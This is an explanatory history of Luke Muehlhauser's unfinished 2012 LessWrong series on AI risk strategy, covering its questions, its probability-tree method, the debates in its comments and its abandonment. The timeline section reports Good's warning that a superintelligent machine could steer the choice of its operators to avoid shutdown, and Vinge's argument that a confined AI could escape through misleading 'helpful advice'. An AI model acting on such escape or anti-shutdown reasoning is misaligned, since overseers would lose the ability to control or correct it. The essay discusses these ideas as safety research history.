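# Luke Muehlhauser's unfinished 2012 series "AI Risk and Opportunity: A Strategic Analysis"

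## What was the series meant to work out?

"AI Risk and Opportunity: A Strategic Analysis" is a series of posts that Luke Muehlhauser began in March 2012 on LessWrong, a community website about rationality, probability and decision theory. At the time, Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute (SI), a small nonprofit that worked on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. He wanted to work out what people who took those risks seriously should do about them. Five posts had appeared by 7 April 2012, but the series nearly stopped after that and left most of the questions he had listed unanswered.

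### The Singularity Institute in 2011

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, and the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins founded SI in 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Its staff worried about an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by AI systems improving AI systems. People at SI often called this the Singularity. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* opens with the classic statement of the idea, published by the statistician I. J. Good in 1965. Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work would also outdo them at designing machines, and human intelligence would soon be far behind.

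SI thought the outcome depended on the machines' goals. It used "Friendly AI" (FAI) for a very capable AI whose goals are good for humanity, and "unfriendly AI" (uFAI) for an AI without such goals. *So You Want to Save the World* (2011), Muehlhauser's survey of open problems, relayed a brief argument by the researcher Daniel Dewey that AI would be unfriendly by default, because human values are complicated and an AI probably won't share them unless someone puts considerable effort into building them in. SI therefore hoped that a Friendly AI would be built before an unfriendly one. In *AI: the Problem with Solutions* (2012), Muehlhauser described safety research as losing a race against research on AI capabilities. He wrote that the first superhuman AI had to be safe because there might be no second chance.

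The Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011), which its president Michael Vassar introduced that August, describes the organisation Muehlhauser was about to lead. SI called itself the only organisation dedicated to reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Its closest counterpart, Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, also studied nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. SI ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, which drew about 1,000 people and had begun to make a profit. It also planned to arrange lines of credit, because paying staff and renting event spaces sometimes left it short of cash.

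SI's plan had three core strategies: to solve open problems in Friendly AI theory, to bring in more people and money, and to run itself better. The last item under the first strategy was to estimate the prospects for general AI and model the paths to an intelligence explosion. SI did not weigh Friendly AI theory against other ways of reducing AI risk in the plan. Muehlhauser became executive director in November 2011, and four months later he publicly reopened the question of which approach to take.

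### The introductory post

Muehlhauser's *AI Risk and Opportunity* (2012) was online by 6 March, when somebody linked to it in a comment elsewhere on LessWrong. In this short post, Muehlhauser asks what readers should do if they already accept both the risk of extinction and the chance of a utopia. He took his wording from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote often on the site and had asked "In what direction should we nudge the future" to make a good outcome more likely and better. Muehlhauser changed Wei Dai's "a positive Singularity" to "a positive intelligence explosion".

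In *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* (2011), Wei Dai considered other ways to phrase the question. One was to ask what quest "we" should embark on to save the world, which he took to be Yudkowsky's instinctive frame, but he worried that talk of quests appeals to the part of the mind that shows off rather than the part that plans. Another was to ask about maximising expected utility, but that seemed too technical for anyone's intuition to grasp. "We" meant SI, FHI, LessWrong and the people around them, so the question is what a small community with little power could do to influence events, a much narrower question than what humanity or a government ought to do.

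The series grew out of an ongoing dispute over whether to try to build Friendly AI directly or make people smarter first. Wei Dai favoured making people smarter first. He argued that there must be some level of intelligence below which nobody can build a Friendly AI, and that humans seem at best barely clever enough to build an unfriendly one. He thought it would be surprising if the two thresholds were the same. He proposed investing in ways to produce more geniuses, such as embryo selection, and trying to delay AI until they had grown up.

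Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 against waiting for enhanced human intelligence before working on Friendly AI. He reasoned that the work does no harm if AI is far harder than enhancement, and that waiting could be fatal if AI is easier. Wei Dai answered that this overlooks a third case, in which unfriendly AI is about as hard as enhancement and Friendly AI is much harder than either. In that case, trying to build Friendly AI would take resources from enhancement and might hasten the disaster. Neither of them had a way to measure these difficulties. In a remark at the root of the planned series, Wei Dai conceded that it was hard to do much better than small improvements on gut instinct.

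Muehlhauser thought people would have to rely on careful reasoning, because nobody can "try" several intelligence explosions and keep the best one. They must predict how events will go and choose their actions beforehand. This is hard to dispute for the intelligence explosion itself, but researchers may still be able to run experiments before it happens. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at FHI, made a similar point in the comments under the introductory post. He wanted to steer dangerous projects towards Oracle AI, an AI that only answers questions and does not act in the world. He argued that researchers could test some of their ideas with an Oracle, whereas the Friendly AI approach depends on getting the theory right without being able to test it.

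Wei Dai was not persuaded, because an Oracle seemed to him a short step from an unfriendly AI and a long way from a Friendly one. He asked what good it did for the first advanced AIs to be Oracles if unfriendly ones followed immediately. Armstrong replied that Oracles would help most if the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI, ran at a medium pace, since people would then have time to use them for experiments. If he was right, how much strategists must settle in advance depends on the speed of the takeoff, which Muehlhauser had listed among the unknowns.

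Muehlhauser recommended three readings: his own paper with Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute (SI), *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*; Yudkowsky's 2008 paper on AI as a positive and negative factor in global risk, which contains the argument for trying AI first; and the philosopher David Chalmers's 2010 analysis of the Singularity. Two of the three came from SI, but he said he was holding the discussion in public mainly to draw on a wide range of outside expertise. SI and FHI researchers had discussed strategy at great length among themselves and published very little of it. SI had also planned to use LessWrong for collaborative problem-solving, following earlier progress there in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose.

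### The questions

Muehlhauser's lists of questions, which he said the series would tackle, are the closest thing to a plan of the work. The contents list in the introductory post doesn't name any future instalments in either its early or its later copy. The early copy lists only the introduction, followed by an ellipsis. The later copy lists six titles and another ellipsis, but he published all six posts, the last in September 2013.

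The introductory post lists 25 questions. Thirteen come from the strategy part of *So You Want to Save the World*, and twelve from participants in a workshop held after the 2011 Singularity Summit. On 1 April 2012 Muehlhauser published a revised list, also of 25, as *AI Risk & Opportunity: Questions We Want Answered*. He dropped three of the workshop's questions: whether people could do Friendly AI research on a seastead (a settlement on the open ocean), whether environmentalists could be persuaded to worry about human extinction, and whether publicity could ever hurt the cause. He gave no reason for the cuts.

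Two questions that Wei Dai had suggested in the comments took their place, along with one about "metacomputational hazards", dangers that arise from what an AI computes or predicts rather than from anything it physically does. For instance, an AI that models people in enough detail might create and delete minds that matter morally, so its designers would want a test to identify computations that are not persons. An Oracle might also give a prediction that comes true only because people heard it.

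Muehlhauser put the list in no particular order. The grouping below is not his.

| Subject | Questions, with their numbers on the April list |
|---|---|
| Forecasting | How to predict technology (1); how AI compares with other existential risks, those that could end humanity or ruin its future (10); economic models of brain emulations and self-improving systems (12); how far neuroscience will feed AI rather than emulation (15); how hard, meaning how fast and sudden, a takeoff will be (20) |
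| Technical difficulty | Which problems people must solve and which they can leave to an AI (11); how hard Friendly AI is (14); whether there is a safe way to upload people (16); whether any Oracle AI is both safe and feasible (22); metacomputational hazards (23) |
| Choice of intervention | Which technologies to speed up (2); how to raise the general standard of reasoning, the "sanity waterline" (5); how to attract money and researchers (6); what to put first (7); where donors do most good (9); how hard it is to stabilise the world and so buy time (19); strategy against technical work (21) |
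| Secrecy | Which open problems are safe to discuss (3) |
| Governments and companies | How to reduce the risk of an arms race (4); how to deal with governments and corporations (8) |
| Running a Friendly AI team | How to be sure it is altruistic (13); what to spend on its security (17); how to recruit (18) |
| Method | How to get better at answering strategy questions (24); how people in other fields answer them (25) |

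The list lacks detail as a research plan. Seventeen of the 25 questions are only one sentence long, and Muehlhauser did not mark which answers depend on which others, although they depend heavily on one another. Deciding what to put first requires some view of how hard Friendly AI is and how long there is to build it. In the 2011 survey he had given the example of a community with ten years, which might do research throughout, or spend seven of them building up money and good reasoning and then hire more and better researchers. In April he asked readers to pick the three to five questions that looked like low-hanging fruit for LessWrong, and he offered an anonymous form for suggestions.

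Question 2 was only one line long, but it raised hard choices about differential technological development, Bostrom's proposal to speed up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it. Vaccines are an easy case, but whole brain emulation (WBE), which means running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer, is more difficult. Uploaded researchers might solve the problems of Friendly AI. But the work needed to copy a brain might first teach engineers enough to build neuromorphic AI, which borrows the brain's design without being a copy of any person and so need not have human values. The workshop's participants guessed, on balance, that nobody should accelerate WBE, chiefly because doing so would bring superintelligence sooner. They admitted many shortcomings in how they had gathered their estimates. In his answers to Muehlhauser's list, Armstrong nevertheless recommended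 pushing for emulation, with the scanning technology first.

Question 3, on secrecy, raises a dilemma that Muehlhauser had described in the 2011 survey. Most work on safe AI designs would, if it succeeded, bring both friendly and unfriendly AI closer, and would especially help those building unfriendly AI. But if nobody does that work, unfriendly AI is the only kind anyone can build. By April he was asking whether it was safe to discuss decision theory at all, although eight months earlier SI had hoped for more public work like LessWrong's progress on that subject. He asked the same about some strategic questions, such as those involving government intervention. Armstrong saw little to gain from restricting discussion of most problems, because people had already published so much.

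Muehlhauser wrote in *So You Want to Save the World* that governments would probably race to develop general AI once they saw it as feasible, because it is in one sense a weapon for dominating the globe. Carl Shulman had argued in 2009 for cooperative control of its development, and Muehlhauser thought this proposal needed more extensive analysis. Governments and companies might fund safety work, but AI companies would resist attempts to hold back dangerous technologies, and governments might nationalise advanced research groups, including their safety researchers. In the April post, Muehlhauser asked whether Eric Drexler's dealings with the US government over molecular nanotechnology held any lessons. Armstrong suggested measures against a race between companies, including cross-ownership of shares and rewards for publishing interim results. He also wanted military development of AI to take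 priority over commercial and academic development, but did not explain why.

Muehlhauser never states who he expects to build advanced AI, but the wording of his questions suggests that he sees the danger in other people, at companies, universities or governments, and expects a dedicated Friendly AI team to provide safety. That team would have to recruit, guard its work and find a way to prove its good intentions. The questions also use "we" for the people who might stabilise the world so that they can work slowly. When a commenter asked whether a few nice people at SI should be trusted with the power to shape the universe, Muehlhauser replied "Hell no" and pointed to the question about altruism on his own list. He also wrote that he was not wedded to building Friendly AI, and certainly not to having nine researchers do it in a basement.

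Armstrong replied to the seasteading question that if governments ever cared enough about AI for the location of the research to matter, a small independent group would most likely not be the one to develop it. He expected that attempts to stop dangerous projects would fail, and thought safety researchers would do better to offer companies useful tools for making their AIs safer than to nag them.

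## Which posts appeared, and what did they say?

The posts in Muehlhauser's series, which opened with *AI Risk and Opportunity*, appeared on the following dates.

| Date | Post | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2012 | A Strategic Analysis | Introduction and first list of questions |
| 21 March 2012 | Humanity's Efforts So Far | History of concern about AI |
| 31 March 2012 | A Timeline of Early Ideas and Arguments | Dated list of ideas up to 1993 |
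| 1 April 2012 | Questions We Want Answered | Revised list of questions |
| 7 April 2012 | Strategic Analysis Via Probability Tree | A method for comparing outcomes and actions |
| 27 September 2013 | Intelligence Amplification and Friendly AI | Whether to make people smarter first |

The last post came almost eighteen months after the fifth, but Muehlhauser labelled it part of the series. He attempts analysis only in the last two posts.

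### The history

Muehlhauser wrote the second post to bring readers "up to speed" and warned that he would not tackle any strategy questions in it. He began with the English writer Samuel Butler, who worried in 1863 that people were building their own successors. Novelists and playwrights took up the idea. In a 1935 story by John W. Campbell, a machine set to design a better machine improves itself faster and faster. Muehlhauser thought this was perhaps the earliest description of the process that I. J. Good named an intelligence explosion thirty years later.

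In 1970 Good also hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980, and he proposed an association to do this. Muehlhauser could find no such body before the Extropy Institute, a futurist group, in 1991, or SI in 2000. He was alarmed that early AI scientists who expected to succeed between the 1950s and the 1970s had shown so little interest in safety, and he thought humanity was lucky that they had misjudged the difficulty.

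The modern part of the story starts in 1993, when the novelist Vernor Vinge popularised Good's idea. Discussion then moved to mailing lists, where people debated Friendly AI and Oracle AI long before anyone published academic papers on them. Muehlhauser picked out three members of these lists. Yudkowsky later founded SI. The economist Robin Hanson expected a slower intelligence explosion than Yudkowsky did, and saw conflict between humans and machines as one case of a general rule that faster change causes conflict between generations. Bostrom had called in 1997 for a predictive kind of philosophy, and by 2012 he was writing a book on superintelligence.

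Muehlhauser ended the post by summarising what two decades of concern about AI risk had produced. People had spent hundreds of thousands of hours talking about it and had founded a few organisations, and some wealthy donors were willing to pay for the work. Outreach had persuaded some AI researchers to take safety seriously. Research had mostly tried to establish what the problem was and how much to worry about it, and Muehlhauser wrote that most of the known problems were not well defined. This summary is the most useful part of the post for strategy, because it shows how little there was to build on. He did not try to judge which of these efforts had reduced the risk, or by how much.

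Readers objected to the biographies. One laughed out loud on reaching a section headed "Eliezer Yudkowsky" and suggested naming it after his contributions, since outsiders already accused LessWrong of worshipping him. Another compared the tone to a school history textbook. They had a point, because Yudkowsky's childhood test scores have no bearing on what to do about AI. But Muehlhauser had apologised in the post for giving a colleague the most space, and he also criticised Yudkowsky's work. He called the 2001 book-length *Creating Friendly AI* "both frustrating and brilliant", complained that it was disorganised, and listed more than thirty earlier works that Yudkowsky could have cited. One reader reported that the summary had reduced his hero worship of Yudkowsky by 20 to 40 per cent.

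The wiki contributor pedrochaves later condensed the history in the series into a reference article, *History of AI Risk Thought*.

### The timeline

Ten days later Muehlhauser posted a timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, that covered some of the same material by idea instead of by person. It included only new ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe and stopped at 1993. He concluded that the ideas had developed gradually as they passed from person to person over many decades, rather than coming from a few great men.

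Several of the thirteen entries concern questions on Muehlhauser's list. On arms races, a writer named Cade argued in 1966 that a nation guided by a superhuman machine would dominate the world, so other nations would have to hand over control to machines of their own or submit. Good pointed out in 1970 that nobody could rely on switching off a superintelligent machine, since it might recommend its own operators, choose older men who didn't fear for their jobs, and eventually replace them with robots. In 1982 Good raised the possibility of building the machine first and then asking it to solve the philosophical problems of ethics. Thirty years later, Muehlhauser was also asking which problems people could leave to an AI.

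In 1993, Vinge argued against confinement by asking readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of the prisoner's time, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. The argument applies to Oracle AI because an Oracle that only answers questions would be giving this kind of advice.

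Wei Dai doubted that the timeline had been worth Muehlhauser's time, because knowing who first had an idea does little to help people decide what to do now. Muehlhauser replied that his assistants had done most of the work on the two historical posts. He thought the history could reduce hero worship and help people predict how often others would reach the same conclusions independently. He had also seen a remote chance of finding a good idea that was new to him, but admitted he had found none. Open Philanthropy's 2016 copy of *AI Risk & Opportunity* preserves the exchange.

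The timeline is weak evidence that people arrived at these ideas independently. Good had worked with Alan Turing during the war, so their entries may not be independent. Muehlhauser also listed only people who contributed to the case for concern, and a commenter accused him of cherry-picking for that reason. Muehlhauser asked for examples of criticism from before 1993, and the commenter offered none. Still, readers can't tell from the timeline how many others considered the danger and dismissed it.

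### The probability tree

After the revised questions of 1 April, Muehlhauser turned to a way of answering them. A probability tree is a diagram that splits the future into exclusive branches, each with a probability. His first split asks which of five events will come first, and he gave each a value purely for illustration:

- Friendly AI: .01
- unfriendly AI: .52
- whole brain emulation: .07
- doom: .35
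- something else: .05

The values add up to 1, as they must if exactly one of the five comes first. Since unfriendly AI has its own branch, "doom" must mean a catastrophe with some other cause.

Each circle in the diagram is a chance node, where the future could go several ways. Each triangle is a terminal node, where a branch ends and the analyst assigns a utility, a number for how good that outcome is. Muehlhauser assigned only one utility, zero for doom. He left the other branches open because more could happen along them. For instance, if emulation comes first, somebody might still build a friendly or unfriendly AI later.

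Adding such later events expands the tree "downstream", while adding the earlier events that help determine which of the five comes first expands it "upstream". Muehlhauser imagined a tree with hundreds or thousands of nodes. Software could then vary one input at a time to show which changes most affect the outcome, and so what people should do now.

He also wanted to make the tree "more actionable" by adding interventions. His example was a "private push", in which somebody outside government who cares about safety invests at least $30 billion in whole brain emulation within 30 years. This investor might have a small chance of reaching emulation before any state, uploading Friendly AI researchers, and having them solve the problem before anyone built an unfriendly AI.

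Muehlhauser did not work through the comparison, but a small example shows how it would work. The "no push" row uses his illustrative values, and all the other numbers are invented.

| | Friendly AI first | Unfriendly AI first | Emulation first | Doom first | Other first | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of outcome | 100 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 20 | |
| No push | .01 | .52 | .07 | .35 | .05 | 4.8 |
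| Push | .01 | .49 | .12 | .33 | .05 | 6.8 |

The expected utility is the sum of each probability multiplied by the utility above it. This gives 1 + 2.8 + 1 = 4.8 without the push and 1 + 4.8 + 1 = 6.8 with it, so the push looks worthwhile. But the 40 for emulation rests on a guess that emulation has a 40% chance of leading to Friendly AI, worth 100, and a 60% chance of leading to unfriendly AI, worth nothing. If a hurried project taught engineers how to build neuromorphic AI, and this lowered the 40% chance to 20%, the expected utility with the push would be only 4.4, which is worse than doing nothing. The push is worthwhile only if that chance stays above about 23%, and nobody in 2012 could have said whether it would. The table also leaves out the $30 billion, which the investor could have spent on something else.

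One commenter found a mistake in Muehlhauser's diagram of the private push. He had attached the outcomes with a push and the outcomes without one to the same node, but the probabilities should add up to 1 separately for each case, as in the table above. The mistake mattered because the diagram's purpose was to compare the two cases. As an easy fix, the commenter suggested adding an earlier split between "push" and "no push".

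Another reader complained that Muehlhauser explained how to use the trees but not how to assign the probabilities or why anyone should care. Muehlhauser had promised an introduction to a method, and he provided one, calling the tree an "initial attempt" and its numbers illustrative. The post did not contain the strategic analysis named in the title, and he said that the full model was much too large a project for him to undertake at the time.

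Muehlhauser himself raised the most serious doubt when he worried, in lines a commenter quoted back to him, that filling a tree with made-up probabilities might not help. The commenter was more pessimistic and argued that the categories did not match the work people would do. Ordinary AI research might produce a Friendly AI through some simple insight, while an attempt at Friendly AI might produce an unfriendly one of an entirely different kind. The commenter thought nobody could estimate the chances without knowing how the AI would work.

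This objection counts more against using a tree to decide whether to spend the $30 billion than against Muehlhauser's intended use, which was to vary the inputs and see which ones matter. Even with invented numbers, the example above shows that it is worth studying what would happen after emulation.

Muehlhauser recognised that trees soon become unmanageable, and suggested influence diagrams, which show how variables affect one another without repeating every branch. He mentioned Analytica, a modelling program, for building them. According to Analytica's *Could humans lose control over advanced artificial intelligence*, seven researchers on the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project later used the program to map the arguments about AI risk, and left the probabilities for a second phase.

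### The sixth post

In September 2013 Muehlhauser returned to the dispute that had started the series, over whether to build Friendly AI directly or make people smarter first, which he called intelligence amplification. He described his thoughts as quickly sketched, but this is the only place in the series where he argues for an answer to a strategic question.

Wei Dai had argued that Friendly AI might be too hard for unenhanced humans, but Muehlhauser doubted it. He thought people with IQs of 130 to 170 could solve the problem in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right questions and were not racing against unfriendly AI, which is easier to build. If they failed, he expected the cause to be a lack of rationality and philosophical skill, and he was not confident that these improve with IQ above about 140. He did cite a study to suggest that atheism, which he took as a sign of rationality,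 keeps rising with IQ above that level. When a reader could not find this in the study, Muehlhauser conceded that it showed only that the most prestigious scientists were more atheistic than ordinary ones. He wrote that he had other reasons to think many of the prestigious ones had IQs above 140.

Muehlhauser gave more weight to the concern that any powerful way of raising intelligence would probably spread widely and speed up economic growth and science in general. He leaned, "sadly", towards the view that a slower-growing world had a better chance of getting Friendly AI, which counted against amplification. Giving the technology only to safety researchers would avoid this problem, but he thought that would be very hard.

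One commenter replied that Muehlhauser had asked the wrong question, because a team of ordinary experts might be able to build a Friendly AI but still be more likely than a smarter team to wrongly believe they had succeeded. If there is only one chance, that difference, which his estimate of 50 to 150 years does not cover, could matter more than how long the work takes.

### The debate under the introduction

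Readers did much of the strategic arguing in the comments on *AI Risk and Opportunity*. Stuart Armstrong of FHI answered most of the questions on Muehlhauser's first list, some in one word. He said it would be very difficult to stabilise the world and buy time. He thought Friendly AI was probably extraordinarily hard and wanted more work on partial solutions, such as Oracles and AIs designed to have little impact on the world. He saw little useful data on the speed of takeoff and recommended planning for several scenarios instead of estimating probabilities. He advised donors to fund SI, FHI and similar groups, and to put them in contact with policymakers.

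Wei Dai asked Armstrong where he disagreed with his colleagues. Armstrong said he was more worried about AI than others at FHI, who did not accept that an AI would inevitably improve itself explosively and take over. They had put probabilities on a chain of statements: that AI is possible this century, that it would then improve explosively, that this would end in disaster, and so on. The estimates ranged from 20% to 80%, and Armstrong recalled that they multiplied to between 10% and 20%.

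The result is plausible, since three steps at 50% each give 12.5%. But three steps at 20% give less than 1%, and three at 80% give about 51%, so the total depends heavily on the individual figures, which Armstrong could not find. His recollection is therefore a rough report of what some colleagues believed, with much less support than the step-by-step estimate Joe Carlsmith later published at Open Philanthropy.

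Armstrong, unlike SI, thought nobody was likely to finish a Friendly AI in time. Vladimir Nesov, another regular on the site, asked how an Oracle could be the better choice if it was less likely to work. It could be better if its higher chance of being finished outweighed its lower chance of being safe once finished. In an invented example, a Friendly AI project with a 2% chance of being finished and a 90% chance of then being safe would succeed 1.8% of the time, while an Oracle project with chances of 30% and 10% would succeed 3% of the time.

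Nesov also feared that AI researchers might treat a set of Oracle safety guidelines as a solution and stop worrying, which could be worse than never having noticed the problem. Armstrong replied that, in his experience, getting these researchers to admit there might be safety issues was over 90% of the difficulty. Wei Dai preferred to let Friendly AI researchers decide which experiments they needed and build limited systems for those, because a general Oracle seemed unnecessarily dangerous.

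Muehlhauser and Wei Dai also debated whether to do Friendly AI research in public. Muehlhauser relayed a suggestion that a project might resemble the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where leading scholars do research without having to teach. Wei Dai asked how anyone could keep secrets at such a project. Muehlhauser answered that the researchers could stick to relatively safe problems, such as coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.

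Wei Dai doubted that the safe problems would stay separate from the dangerous ones. To work out what people would want, researchers must understand what a preference is, which leads to decision theory and then to reasoning under logical uncertainty. That knowledge could also help somebody build an unfriendly AI. He argued that it is hard to tell in advance which problems are safe, and hard to stop once research has momentum. He had begun to worry that decision theory was dangerous, and even he was having trouble stopping. A growing field would also attract people who cared less about security and wanted to publish to improve their reputations.

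Muehlhauser wrote that he and Yudkowsky agreed with these points. Yudkowsky was "pretty set" on a small, closed team, while Muehlhauser was still looking for alternatives. In the history post, Muehlhauser reported that SI had left almost all of its technical work from 2005 to 2007 unpublished, partly to avoid speeding up AI. By 2012, however, it was encouraging outside associates to publish. Wei Dai asked why nobody had raised the danger in discussions about whether to publish papers on decision theory.

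Nesov defended open research as a temporary measure. He thought a closed project would probably never get going without public theory and trained mathematicians who believed in the problem. He thought researchers should close the work later, as they came nearer to building something, but that it was too early to do so because the existing theory amounted to nothing. He recalled putting the chance of never solving Friendly AI at about 95% if people worked on it before emulation arrived, and 97% if they waited.

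On those figures, early work raises the chance of success from 3% to 5%, even if it also makes disaster more likely in any given decade. Wei Dai objected that Nesov was neglecting other routes to a good outcome. He argued that if open research brought unfriendly AI sooner, there would be less time to develop emulated or smarter people, who might have a much better chance of building a Friendly AI. Nesov thought these people's chance would be tiny too. They therefore disagreed largely about how well enhanced or emulated researchers would do, and neither had any evidence about that.

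Muehlhauser twice put off saying whether safety researchers should publish their work. He first told Wei Dai that he hoped to discuss the question in more detail "when my strategic analysis series gets there". Later in the thread he again promised to come back to it, saying there were lots of details to consider. He never published that instalment, and the 2013 post on intelligence amplification does not discuss the question.

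## Why did the series stop?

Muehlhauser seems never to have announced that the series was over. He came closest to explaining why it stopped in July 2012, three months after the post on probability trees, when he reviewed SI's progress on its 2011 plan. He admitted that the staff had done little to estimate the level of AI risk, and wished SI could have afforded to pay a researcher for more work like *AI Risk and Opportunity*.

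By July, then, he regarded the series as unfinished and hoped somebody else could continue it. MIRI's *2012 winter matching challenge* (2012), a fundraising appeal from that December, listed the series among SI's accomplishments for the year. SI's plans for the coming months included several papers, some ebooks, posts by Yudkowsky on open problems in Friendly AI and a search for mathematicians, but no further instalments of the series.

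In 2013 Muehlhauser said that paying people to write up strategy had mostly failed, so lack of money can't be the whole explanation. He thought very few people could do this work well, and he was busy running the organisation.

### The size of the job

When the series halted in April 2012, the only reason Muehlhauser had given for not going further was that a full probability tree was too large a project for him at the time. That reason doesn't explain why he stopped posting, since he could have taken up the 25 questions one at a time, as he did with intelligence amplification in 2013.

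Muehlhauser also seems to have lost confidence in the method. Later in 2012 he told Wei Dai that SI and FHI were still in the "qualitative stage" that normally comes before quantitative analysis, and repeated his worry that a tree of made-up probabilities would not help. He thought some smaller problems were ready for quantitative analysis. For example, researchers could add AI data to an existing database of how fast technologies improve, and use it to forecast when AI and whole brain emulation would arrive.

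Wei Dai doubted that numbers would help much, because the considerations differ so much that each may need a new method. He gave the example of a small Friendly AI team working in secret and with limited time. He thought there must be a limit to how confident such a team could reasonably be that its design was correct. That limit matters a great deal to strategy, but he knew no way to estimate it except by making it up. Solving that problem alone could take a team several years, so he asked how SI hoped to produce strategic recommendations in two. Muehlhauser answered that the recommendations would not be final, and that many would favour actions that both made progress and taught SI something, such as how hard Friendly AI is. He had apparently given up on the tree but was still pursuing the aim of the series.

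In MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014), Muehlhauser estimated that a typical in-depth analysis post took 10 to 60 person-hours. At that rate, one post on each of the 25 questions would have taken 250 to 1,500 hours, or roughly 6 to 37 full-time weeks for one person. The organisation's director probably couldn't have done that much work alone, though an organisation could.

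Those hours would not have produced many answers either. In the same review, Muehlhauser guessed that it might take ten PhD theses' worth of work to get a "2:1 Bayesian update" on an important strategic variable, such as the speed of takeoff. An update of that size requires evidence twice as likely under one hypothesis as under its rival, and would move someone who thought the two equally likely to 67% confidence in the first. If he was right, no series of blog posts could have settled the questions on his list. However, he wrote this almost two years after the series stalled and may not have thought so in 2012.

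### Other work in 2012

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of SI on LessWrong. He thought SI's central arguments were wrong and poorly made, and saw no specific evidence that its staff were suited to their chosen task. He also thought they had neglected "tool AI", software that works out the best options and displays them but leaves people to act. Yudkowsky answered the point about tool AI, and on 10 July Muehlhauser replied to the criticisms of the organisation.

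Karnofsky's critique appeared more than three weeks after the tree post, so it can't explain why the posts first stopped, but it may have kept Muehlhauser from resuming them. In his July review of the 2011 plan, he cited both replies to Karnofsky as part of SI's work on analysing AI risk, which suggests he thought they provided some of the analysis he had planned for the series. But he never said that he had put the series aside to answer Karnofsky.

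Muehlhauser had many other demands on his time. SI was setting up the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a separate organisation to teach clear thinking, and in July he said this was the main reason SI had made less progress than he had hoped. He called reforming SI his greatest challenge. Fundraising was also difficult, and one donor never paid a pledge of $46,000. Other donors were anxious for SI to shift from movement-building to Friendly AI research, a change Muehlhauser had wanted since he became director.

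Even so, he found time that spring to start another series, "How to Purchase AI Risk Reduction", in which each post described something SI could do with donations. He published at least seven of these posts between May and 6 June. They were proposals, which are quicker to write than analysis, and they might bring in money.

The largest proposal, *A Scholarly AI Risk Wiki* (2012), was for a reference site of more than a hundred articles by selected authors. Muehlhauser said most would contain unpublished research, because most work on AI risk existed only in the heads and private documents of people like Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Shulman and Armstrong. His rough cost estimates add up to $462,000 over two years, about twice what SI hoped to raise in its December appeal.

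Wei Dai preferred to have those people write down their ideas as concisely as possible, in blog posts or papers, and to improve LessWrong's existing wiki. He had noticed that Muehlhauser tended to set out the basics in a scholarly way and then stop before "getting to the good stuff". His two examples were the strategy series and a series on metaethics, and he did not want SI to repeat the pattern on a larger scale. Muehlhauser replied that Wei Dai's suggestions were all in the works, but did not answer the complaint about his writing. By November SI had greatly expanded LessWrong's wiki, in preparation for the more ambitious one.

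The complaint fits the order of the strategy posts, two of which were history and one a list of questions. A series on a different subject had followed the same pattern, which suggests that Muehlhauser had a habit of starting with the basics. That habit explains why the series contained so little analysis when he stopped, but not why he stopped.

Reader interest may also have been a factor, although Muehlhauser never mentioned it as a reason. On LessWrong, the history post eventually received 56 points and the timeline 35, but the revised questions received only 12 and the probability tree 20. His July reply to Karnofsky received 70. He might well have concluded from these scores that readers wanted something else.

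On 6 June, two months after the tree, Muehlhauser wrote in the post *Strategic research on AI risk* that FHI probably had the advantage over SI in strategic research. This gave him a reason to leave that work to FHI.

### Bostrom's book

FHI's largest strategic project was Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which came out in 2014. In 2012 its working subtitle began "A Strategic Analysis", which was also the subtitle of Muehlhauser's series. According to MIRI, Muehlhauser and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours in 2013 commenting on drafts of the book.

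They expected it to do much of the explaining that SI had left undone. *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* (MIRI 2013) gave three reasons for not investing much that year in expository research, Muehlhauser's term for writing up clearly what insiders already know. MIRI and others had already published some of this research, Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy were finishing a survey of proposals for handling AI risk, and Bostrom's book was forthcoming.

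The book was a good substitute for the introductory part of the series, but less so for the answers that were supposed to follow. Muehlhauser told Wei Dai in 2013 that the book had taken many person-years to write and that he was not sure it contained any strategic insights new to insiders. He valued it because it would let more people build on existing work. There is no record of him saying that he dropped the series because of the book, but it is reasonable to infer that the book influenced him, since he often mentioned it when explaining what MIRI would not do.

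### The turn to mathematics

Between January and March 2013, after dozens of hours of planning and advice from more than 20 outsiders, MIRI decided to prioritize Friendly AI mathematics. It continued some strategic research, which it defined as work on how technologies will develop and which actions available today are most promising. Its researcher Carl Shulman was to spend nearly all of 2013 on this work. But MIRI gave three reasons for spending only a minority of its research budget on strategy.

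Good strategic research was hard to buy, because few people had the knowledge and ability to do it. Newcomers could not easily catch up, because most of the existing analysis had not been clearly written up. MIRI also thought it had a comparative advantage in Friendly AI theory, which Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to develop. Academics also took up mathematics more readily than strategy. A mathematician could enjoy a clearly stated problem without sharing MIRI's views about AI, whereas strategic research depended on several assumptions that other researchers might reject. For example, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers commented on a draft of one mathematical result within hours of MIRI posting it.

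That October, Muehlhauser gave Karnofsky and others his own reasons for changing his mind (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, 2013). He thought MIRI had to start making technical progress because nobody else would. He also expected to learn some strategic facts only by trying to build Friendly AI, such as how many possible nearly friendly AIs would be worse than an indifferent one, and how much extra work it would take to avoid them. Other groups, including FHI and CFAR, had by then taken over much of MIRI's earlier work on strategy and community-building.

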